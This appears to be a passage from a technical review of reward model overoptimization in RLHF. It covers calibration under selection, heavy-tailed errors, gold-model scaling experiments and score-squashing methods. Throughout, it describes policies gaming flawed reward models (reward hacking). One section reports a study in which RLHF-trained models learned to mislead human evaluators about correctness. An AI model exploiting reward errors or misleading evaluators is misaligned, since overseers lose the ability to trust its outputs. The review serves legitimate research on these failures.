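Cov(R, A) = E[RA] − E[R] × P(A = 1)

Substituting the first line into the second and dividing by P(A = 1) gives the identity:

E[R | A = 1] = E[R] + Cov(R, A) / P(A = 1)

If the score was calibrated before selection, E[R] is zero. The selected options are then calibrated only if the covariance is also zero, meaning that among options with the same score, the selector is equally likely to keep good and bad ones.

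In Somani and colleagues' example, 1,000 candidates each have a score of 0.10, and 100 of them are good, as the score predicts. A selector keeps 200 candidates, of which 40 are good. Selecting on the score alone would have kept about 20 good ones. The covariance between being kept and being good is therefore (40 − 20)/1,000 = 0.02. Dividing this by the fraction kept, 0.2, gives 0.10, which is the difference between the share of kept candidates that are good (0.20) and their score (0.10).

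Scores stay calibrated after selection if selection depends only on the score and on chance, as with a fixed threshold. They also stay calibrated if selection uses other features, provided the score already makes the best possible use of them. They lose calibration when selection uses further information related to the outcome. In a Microsoft advertising system that Somani and colleagues studied, filters between the model and the auction raised the expected calibration error four- to fivefold with no change to the model.

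The optimizer's curse is consistent with this result because the raw estimates in the normal example were miscalibrated before selection. Options with an estimate of 4 have an average true value of 2, and those with an estimate of −4 have an average of −2. These errors cancel over the whole population, but selection keeps only the high estimates, whose errors all have the same sign. Somani and colleagues call this a composition shift. Relabeling the scores before selection can correct it, but only fitting new labels to the selected options can correct errors from the covariance term.

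Best-of-n uses only scores, but it can still select answers for which a calibrated score is wrong on average. It compares answers to the same prompt, and the other answers' scores can carry information about that prompt. Suppose that answers scored 0.7 are good 90% of the time on easy prompts and 50% of the time on hard ones, with equally many of each. The score is calibrated overall. But if the other answers to easy prompts often score higher, an answer scored 0.7 might be selected 20% of the time on easy prompts and 80% of the time on hard ones. Only 58% of the selected answers scored 0.7 would then be good. To stay calibrated under best-of-n, a reward model generally has to be calibrated on each prompt separately.

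A policy in training seems even further from the safe case. This is an inference, since Somani and colleagues apply the identity only to advertising and recommendation data. At the exact KL-regularized optimum, the change in an answer's probability depends only on its score, so answers to one prompt with equal scores keep their relative proportions and the scores stay calibrated. Real training changes a network's parameters, which shifts the probabilities of many similar answers at once. If a confident tone tends to raise scores, confident answers will become more common at every score level, including wrong answers that reached that level only because of their tone. Tone then provides further information about the outcome.

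Training also produces answers that the starting policy almost never gave, whereas an advertising filter can only remove candidates from an existing pool. Nobody has checked the reward model's calibration on these new answers, so good calibration at the start of training is weak evidence of good calibration at the end.

### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out where in the ranking errors do the most damage. They assume that the true rewards of the starting policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model may put the answers in a different order, but its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. This keeps sharpness fixed, and it means that the KL divergence at the optimum depends only on β. Let g(u) be the true reward of an answer with score u. The theorem says that KL-regularized training reaches an expected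 true reward of

∫₀¹ g(u)·e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

The weight on an answer grows exponentially with its score. At β = 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 0.

They compare reward models that reverse the order of some share of the best answers, or of the worst answers, and order the rest correctly. The formula gives the following true rewards for a few such cases, where 0.5 is the starting point.

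| β | KL divergence | Perfect order | Best 10% reversed | Best 50% reversed | Worst 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.493 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.550 | 0.842 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.974 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.510 | 0.990 |

The table omits reversing the worst 10% because the results would match those for perfect order to three decimals. At β = 0.1, the loss is about a millionth, or about 1/8,000 of the loss from reversing the best 10%.

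Ranking accuracy is a poor guide to which reward model produces the better policy. A reward model that reverses the order of the worst 90% of responses ranks 19% of pairs correctly, while one that reverses the order of the best 10% ranks 99% correctly. Yet the first model produces the better policy once the KL divergence passes about 2.4. Under weak optimization it does much worse than the second, and at β = 0.2 it leaves the policy slightly worse than it started.

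Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from inaccuracy in the high-reward region, and that ranking the top answers correctly is enough to guide training. Their experiments with grading rubrics are consistent with this. The formula also supports it, but shows that some errors at the top are fairly harmless. If the scores reverse the order of the best 10% of answers, even the strongest optimization ends at a true reward of 0.9, because the chosen answer is still among the best 10%. Performance collapses only if the reward model mis-scores a large share of the answers or gives a bad answer the top score. The exponential weight depends on an answer's score, so the dangerous errors are among high-scoring answers, whatever their true reward.

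The theorem assumes that the score is a function of the true reward, so two equally good answers always get the same score. A reward model that overrates long answers breaks this assumption. The theorem also rules out ties, the main fault of a coarse signal, but they are easy to add. If a reward model gives the best 10% of answers the same top score, strong optimization spreads the policy evenly over them, for a true reward of 0.95 at a KL divergence of 2.30. At the same divergence, ranking those answers correctly would give 0.963, and ranking them in reverse would give 0.925. Failing to separate the best answers therefore loses about a third as much true reward as ranking them backwards. Under stronger optimization, the true reward stays at 0.95 with the tied signal but falls toward 0.9 with the reversed one.

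### Low average error without low regret

A few large errors among the top-scoring answers may barely affect a reward model's average accuracy. Suppose a model scores almost every answer exactly right, with true qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one answer in a thousand is worthless and gets a score of 1. The average squared error is only 0.001 and the ranking accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-30 against this model reaches an average true quality of 0.94. Best-of-1,000 falls to 0.37 and best-of-5,000 to 0.01, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a worthless answer.

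A calibrated but coarse signal gives 0.75 to every answer in the better half and 0.25 to every answer in the worse half. Its average squared error is about 20 times that of the previous signal. With this coarse signal, the average quality of the answer best-of-n selects reaches 0.75 within a handful of samples and stays there as n grows. From about n = 285, that is higher than the average quality best-of-n gets with the previous signal.

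Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this problem in general. Their measure of a reward model's quality is ε², the average squared error over the starting policy's answers. Best-of-n can raise the probability of any answer by a factor of at most n, so the average squared error over the selected answers is at most nε². An average error can't exceed the square root of the average squared error, which gives

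average error on the selected answer ≤ √(n·ε²)

The paper proves that in some cases the regret of best-of-n (how far its true reward falls short of a good comparison policy's) matches this bound, growing in proportion to √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. A small n can also increase regret, because the sample may not include a good answer. The best n lies in between, but in practice it is unknown. Even with the best n, the worst-case regret is on the order of ε^(2/3), compared with ε for a pessimistic selection rule that the paper proposes. If ε is 0.01, that is 0.046 compared with 0.01, ignoring constants.

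No method can avoid the problem entirely. If the comparison policy gives only the starting policy's best 1% of answers, every way of using the scores has cases where the regret is at least ¼·√(100·ε²). For the example's ε² of 0.001, this is about 0.08.

These are worst-case results, with the errors placed where they hurt most. Regret can be high when average error is low, and the reverse is also possible. In the normal example, the average squared error was 1, as large as the variance of the true values, and picking from more options still helped. Huang and colleagues say that average squared error may not be the tightest way to measure a reward model's error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) instead bounds the regret of best-of-n using the largest error, which accounts for even rare mistakes, but finding it would mean checking every possible answer.

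### Heavy-tailed errors

In the normal example, adding more options kept helping because very large errors were no more common than very large true values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as the true reward plus an error and examine what happens when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

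Their central theorem says that if the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting policy as small as you like. To construct one, pick a high score t and raise the chance of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log(1 / starting chance of exceeding t)

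With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. For instance, if the starting chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, giving the policy a 1% chance of scoring above 1,000 raises the average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A one-in-100,000 chance of scoring above a million raises it by the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the starting chance were e^(−t) instead, either change would raise the average by about 10, at a divergence of about 10.

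Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy. If the true reward has a light tail and the extreme scores come from errors, the score rises sharply but the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stronger KL penalty doesn't rule it out. But the theorem shows only that these policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics.

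The opposite case is surprisingly benign. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the factor in the KL-regularized formula splits in two:

exp(score/β) = exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β)

The true reward is therefore the same as it would be without errors at the same β, as long as the tails are thin enough for the averages to be finite. The errors only add to the KL divergence. If the true reward and the error are both normal with variance 1, a KL divergence of 2 gives a true reward of 1.41, compared with 2 without errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that with independent, light-tailed errors and an unbounded true reward, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

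That result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward is standard normal, and the score adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, but only for mediocre answers with a true reward between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, and its tail is light. Yet raising the score threshold for accepting answers from 1 to 4 lowers their average true reward from 0.74 to 0.32, because most of the accepted answers are then mediocre ones with large positive noise. As the threshold keeps rising, the average goes to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least noise to pass. The example still shows that independence matters, since with independent noise the average would grow without limit.

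Heavy-tailed errors can be a problem even without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the starting average as the threshold rises. Best-of-n with a large n behaves much like selection with a high threshold.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for best-of-n. It proves that for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores, the winning score grows no faster than a power of log n. The paper also proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in any answer's probability more heavily. With a fixed limit on this divergence, the average score stays bounded. But both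 results limit only the score, and even a modest rise in the score can consist entirely of error.

Whether scores have a heavy tail depends on their scale, not only their order. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that raising normally distributed scores to a high power, while keeping their signs, gives them a heavy tail without changing the ranking, so best-of-n would pick the same answers. For KL-regularized training, a heavy tail is partly a problem of too much sharpness at the top, and squashing the scores into a bounded range keeps the policy from exploiting that tail at small KL divergence. Squashing doesn't correct the order, so under strong optimization the policy still moves to the overrated answers. Kwa and colleagues add that squashing is itself an error if the true reward has a heavy tail. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take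 huge losses into account.

A language model with a limit on answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its scores can't strictly have a heavy tail. In practice, it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that optimization reaches. For bounded scores, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead defines a heavy tail as many answers scoring close to the maximum.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normal. The scores of random token strings were also consistent with a light tail, though one plot was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search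 covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so rarer and more extreme scores could still exist. Overoptimization still occurs in practice, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true reward.

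## Experiments in which the true reward is known

We could choose the errors in the four-answer example and the normal model, but a trained reward model's errors have to be measured. Measuring them with human judges is expensive because it takes many judgments at each of many levels of optimization. Researchers therefore usually replace the judges with a strong "gold" model and define its scores as the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and a weaker reward model learns from those labels. An optimizer then raises the weaker model's scores, and the gold model scores the resulting answers.

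### The true reward rises and then falls

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as the winner. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each reward model, using best-of-n with n up to 60,000 and policy-gradient training without a KL penalty.

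With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell while the score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple formulas fit the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: d × (α − β·d)

policy gradient: d × (α − β·log d)

α determines the initial rise and β the later decline. The best-of-n formula was chosen using only results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

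The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so the gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. That takes a lot of sampling, because the divergence of best-of-n is only log n − (n − 1)/n. If the peak were at n = 100, the gain would reach zero at about 5 million samples. Under the policy-gradient formula, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. But policy-gradient training also needs far more divergence for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the strength of different optimizers.

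One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small reward model, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a reward model score of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about a tornado, with a score of 0.90 and a true reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a description of a pothole, with a score of 0.95 and a true reward of 0.55. The decline in true reward is an average over many questions, and results for individual questions vary irregularly. The gold model, which supplies the true reward, also scored the pothole above the sponge, so a higher gold score doesn't always mean a better answer.

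Larger reward models gave higher peaks in true reward and slower declines afterward. More data also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues expect the decline to come mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model might overrate answers much longer than any it was trained on. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because the true reward would then keep rising with the score, as in the shrinkage example.

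Better-calibrated scores wouldn't have prevented the decline either. The gold model always labeled one answer as better, even when the two were nearly equal, so its labels didn't show how confident it was, and the reward models came out miscalibrated. Gao and colleagues corrected this after the experiments by multiplying each reward model's scores by a constant, chosen to match the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs. This rescaling has no effect on best-of-n, and they think it would have made little difference to policy-gradient training because their training algorithm adjusts for the scale of the loss.

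Optimizing against a flawed reward model doesn't always raise the true reward before lowering it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes a small model with a handful of possible outputs and an exactly known true reward, which averages 0.31 before optimization. When the reward model overrates two outputs that are rare at the start, the true reward climbs to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 as optimization gets stronger. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. The familiar rise and fall therefore depends on the worst errors being on outputs that are rare before optimization.

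### Sharpness and ranking accuracy in real training runs

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and the amount of data, which changes many properties of the scores at once. Razin and colleagues tried to separate sharpness from ranking accuracy to test their theorem that low reward variance slows training. They used the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward and the language model Pythia-2.8B as the policy.

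Five of the seven reward signals were reward models trained on about 33,000 prompts. Their training data compared the policy's own answers for some share of the prompts, and answers from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset written by other models, for the rest. The sixth signal was the true reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which leaves the ranking perfect but lowers the variance. The seventh was the true reward itself.

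| Signal | Reward variance | Ranking accuracy on the policy's answers | Ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

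Before training, they rescaled each signal to have a total variance of 1 over a sample of 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. A signal's reward variance is therefore roughly the share of its total variance that lies between answers to the same prompt. That share is about 63% for the sharpest model and 26% for the true reward. The rest is variation between prompts, which doesn't help the policy choose an answer, because the training method uses only the gap between each answer's score and that of one other answer to the same prompt.

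After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in true reward. Ranking accuracy correlated negatively with the increase in true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. The signal that ranked answers perfectly but had low variance improved the policy significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

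This looks like a clear win for sharpness, but the evidence is thinner than the correlations suggest. They cover only six signals, since they leave out the true reward. Across the five trained reward models, variance and ranking accuracy on the policy's own answers are almost perfectly correlated (0.999), so these models can't show which of the two was responsible for the improvement. The negative correlation for ranking accuracy comes from the one artificial signal. And that signal was not simply duller than the others: it gave the policy almost nothing to learn from on half of the prompts. (Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of prompts or the amount of shrinkage made no significant difference to the trends.)

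They repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B and several changes to the set-up. These are the correlations with the increase in true reward after one epoch:

| Set-up | Reward variance | Ranking accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and ranking accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores normalized differently | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
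| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

With six signals, a correlation needs to be about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and variance alone reaches that only in the first row. The combined measure, which averages variance with ranking accuracy on both kinds of answers, does better in every row. In the last row, the five trained reward models had similar variances, from 0.69 to 0.76, and no measure predicted the improvement in true reward well. Variance correlates much more consistently with the increase in the training score, at 0.89 or above in every set-up except the last, where it is 0.66. So sharpness reliably predicts how fast a policy raises its training score, but how much the true reward rises with it depends on whether the ranking is right.

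In another experiment, which shows the same split more clearly, Razin and colleagues trained six policies of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters against four public reward models. For every policy, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest ranking accuracy on the policy's answers. It always produced the largest increase in its own score, but the lowest or second-lowest increase in true reward. As their theory predicts, no reward model was best for every policy.

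### The order of the signals depends on the length of training

Sharp learned rewards had an advantage over the true reward only early in training. Razin and colleagues trained for six epochs and counted half of the training prompts as an epoch, so the first two epochs amount to about one pass through the data. With further training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned reward models, and sometimes fell. The reward models that did worst in this respect ranked UltraFeedback answers well but the policy's own answers poorly.

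The signals also compare differently if we measure optimization by KL divergence instead of time. To reach a given true reward, a policy trained on the perfectly ranking signal moved significantly less from its starting point than one trained on a less accurate reward model. In the four-answer example, T was likewise ahead of D at the same penalty but behind it at equal divergence. Developers who stop after a fixed number of steps will favor sharp rewards more than those who stop at a fixed divergence.

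*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports reversals of this kind in creative writing. The reward models, or judges, are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, while "answer-only" judges give only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold model, and the policies and other judges ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

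On a fixed set of human-written stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the answer-only judge trained a policy with a higher peak rating from the gold model. After the peak, policies trained by thinking judges lost an average of 130 Elo points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others. (On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.)

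In one pair of runs, a policy trained with a thinking judge that had itself been trained for the task peaked at 803 points but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge scored 542. Which judge produced the better policy therefore depended on when training stopped. Training the judge for longer didn't always improve the policy either. A judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

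Score spread can't explain these reversals, because the judges gave only verdicts. The cause probably involved which pairs the judges got wrong and which pairs reached the policy. The trainer asked for a verdict on each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts canceled out. Raychev and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Their thinking and answer-only judges were also trained by different methods, so the results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training a policy.

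These results suggest tracking ranking accuracy during training instead of measuring it once. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this with two gold models, Skywork-8B and GPT-4.1 Nano. Every 50 steps, it measures how often the reward model and the gold model agree on pairs of the current policy's answers.

Another response is to retrain the reward model on fresh answers as the policy changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' policy-gradient formula implies that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β·d·log k to the final true reward. In practice, the policy can quickly overoptimize against the new reward model too. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses an expert language model as the gold model. When the reward model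 learned only from the expert's numerical scores, each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimized against it again within 200 training steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust to overoptimization.

### The "accuracy paradox"

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than highly accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller family of language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. The reward models were checkpoints saved at different stages of training, and each classified answers for relevance, factuality or completeness. The best policies came from checkpoints in the middle of the accuracy range.

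Chen and colleagues had no reliable true reward to judge the policies by, so they used three other learned reward models, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. These were hardly more accurate than the best reward models used in training, which reached about 69%, 77% and 70%. When an evaluation model that is wrong in nearly a third of cases scores one policy slightly above another, the difference could come from better answers or from the model's errors.

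Their method of finding the best policy adds to the doubt. They searched for the highest point on a surface covering many checkpoints and lengths of training, and their published settings list a single random seed. The top score in such a search is partly due to luck, an effect known as the optimizer's curse, and it will often fall in the middle because most of the candidates are there. They also suggest that moderately accurate reward models help by giving more varied rewards, but the reward model that worked best for factuality gave less varied rewards than the most accurate one.

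Moderately accurate rewards could still have been better than more accurate ones in these runs. Razin and colleagues' results show how that can happen in a short run if the less accurate reward model is sharper. But Chen and colleagues' study doesn't establish that accuracy itself does harm, and they say their conclusions need testing on other datasets and larger models.

### How much optimization a dataset supports

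Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the true reward depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their model draws the true reward of each possible answer independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant, so p represents how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The gain has two upper limits, and the smaller one applies.

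One limit comes from the KL budget. For a policy that knows nothing about the rewards, the chosen answer's reward is just a normal draw. A standard inequality then says that a policy within a divergence K of it can gain at most

K/t + t·σ²/2

for any positive t. The smallest value of this expression, at t = √(2K)/σ, is σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and choosing any other answer gains nothing on average because nothing is known about it. The data can at most identify the best relevant answer it contains. It contains at most about 2pM relevant answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2·log(2pM)).

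Aouad and colleagues also show that well-chosen comparisons get close to these limits. Comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers uses M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. Picking the best relevant answer then gains about σ√(2·log(p√(2M))). For large M, this is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit, because taking the square root of M only halves its logarithm. The same law holds with a worse constant when the labels are noisy.

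According to this law, extra data has rapidly diminishing returns. Ignoring constants, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 11%. Doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The KL budget should grow in line with log M. For best-of-n, whose divergence is about log n − 1, ten times as much data therefore justifies about ten times as many samples.

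The reward model in the proof gives each answer its expected true reward given the data, so it is calibrated and stays calibrated under any policy that has no further information about the rewards. Optimizing hard against it therefore doesn't lower the expected true reward, which levels off once the policy has used all the information in the data. The declines that Gao and colleagues observed come from scores that differ from the expected true reward given the data, rather than from a shortage of data alone.

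To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They made 300 comparisons for each of up to 1,000 prompts, which gave datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each dataset, they optimized against the reward model on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward at any n.

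For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell the two laws apart. √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. For the larger reward models, √(log M) fit better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin when the labels were noiseless. When about a third of the winners were switched to make the labels noisy, all the fits were slightly worse, and log M fit slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest model. Reweighting the sampled answers by the KL-regularized formula gave similar results to best-of-n.

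The evidence for slowly diminishing returns to data is therefore good, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. The fits have a free intercept, so they test the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain. They also test only the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so the advice to increase K with log M rests mainly on the theorem. Nobody has yet tested the law on human preferences or on policies trained by gradient updates.

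### What a gold model can't show about people

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation of their experiments, which capture the mismatch between a reward model and the labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model overrates long or confident answers, a policy that learns to produce them counts as a success, because the experiments treat the gold model's score as the true reward. The experiments miss even more when the reward model and the gold model are similar, because the two are likely to share errors.

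Raychev and colleagues' experiment had this problem. Their gold judge, the smaller judges and the policies all came from the Qwen3 family. The gold judge had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, which doesn't guarantee that it can judge what an optimized policy writes. When another Qwen3 judge compared the best outputs from two of the matched settings, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold rating had the same opening line.

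A gold model can also be too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates human annotators to test training methods. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (66%). Yet experiments with these labels gave qualitatively different results from those with human labels, especially on overoptimization. To imitate people better, Dubois and colleagues used 13 simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. The simulator then ranked training methods in nearly the same order as human feedback did (rank correlation 0.98). Gao and colleagues found overoptimization without noisy labels, so noise isn't necessary for it, but a simulation with the wrong kind of noise can be misleading about when it happens.

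People's judgment can also get worse as the policy improves at persuading them. This can't happen with a gold model, because its scores define the true reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on a reward learned from human preferences increased people's approval of a model's answers, but not necessarily the answers' correctness. The rate at which evaluators misjudged correctness rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% after it on a question-answering task, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. Models trained on the true reward misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the other models learned to exploit human weaknesses because of flaws in the learned reward.

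## Experiments that change the spread of scores but not their order

Different reward models usually differ in both the order and the spread of their scores, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. An experiment can instead transform one reward model's scores without changing the order of answers to the same prompt. Ranking accuracy then stays fixed while sharpness changes. The transformation also changes calibration, so these experiments can't separate the effects of spread and calibration. Best-of-n picks the same answers before and after the transformation, so the tests need an optimizer that responds to the gaps between scores, such as policy-gradient training.

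### Compressing the highest scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced a reward model's score r with

log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference, and they count an answer as good if it wins that comparison. Their aim was a policy that multiplies each answer's starting probability by P(good)^(1/β). The KL-regularized optimum multiplies it by exp(score/β), so the right score is log P(good).

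*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, a method called Preference as Reward (PAR). The table shows how much a two-point rise in the raw score adds to each reward.

| Rise in r − r_ref | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid (PAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| −2 to 0 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.38 |
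| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Both transformations shrink the score gaps between answers well above the reference. PAR also shrinks the gaps between very bad answers, while the log-sigmoid leaves them almost unchanged.

Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, people would see little difference between the two answers, and a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably. Yet at β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid of the scores multiplies it by 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about ten billion and 1.09.

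Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They trained it for helpfulness or harmlessness using PPO, a policy-gradient method, at several KL penalty strengths. The reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, and the reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

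At every KL divergence, policies trained on the transformed reward had a higher win rate than those trained on the raw one, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. They gave fewer answers with very high scores and fewer with very low ones. They also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored higher.

The comparison used policies at equal KL divergence, so the gain can't come simply from weaker optimization. It could have two other sources. Squashing gives less weight to doubtful distinctions between good answers, and it also shifts effort from prompts the policy already handles well to those it handles badly. The second effect could help even if the reward model made no errors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

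Adding the transformed helpfulness and harmlessness scores together also improved best-of-n. Adding two transformed scores can change the order of answers, so that result is not about spread. For example, if one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality and another has chances of 45% and 99%, their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed scores favor the first answer.

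### Centering and capping

Wang and colleagues found that neither half of the transformation worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because the gaps between scores stayed the same. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than using raw scores.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the level of scores across prompts, so a score of 5 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Without centering, the log-sigmoid shrinks the gap between scores of 5 and 6 from 1 to 0.004 but leaves a gap of 0.99 between scores of −5 and −4. Its cap thus removes nearly all of the signal from some prompts and almost none from others, regardless of how good the answers are.

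Fu and colleagues found the same with the sigmoid. The uncentered version did much worse than PAR, though PAR needed only one reference answer per prompt to work well. They also tried a bounded curve that was almost flat at the reference score and steepest three points above it. Policies learned slowly from it at first and later fell into reward hacking, with scores rising as quality declined. So capping the reward doesn't prevent hacking if the curve is steepest among the highest scores.

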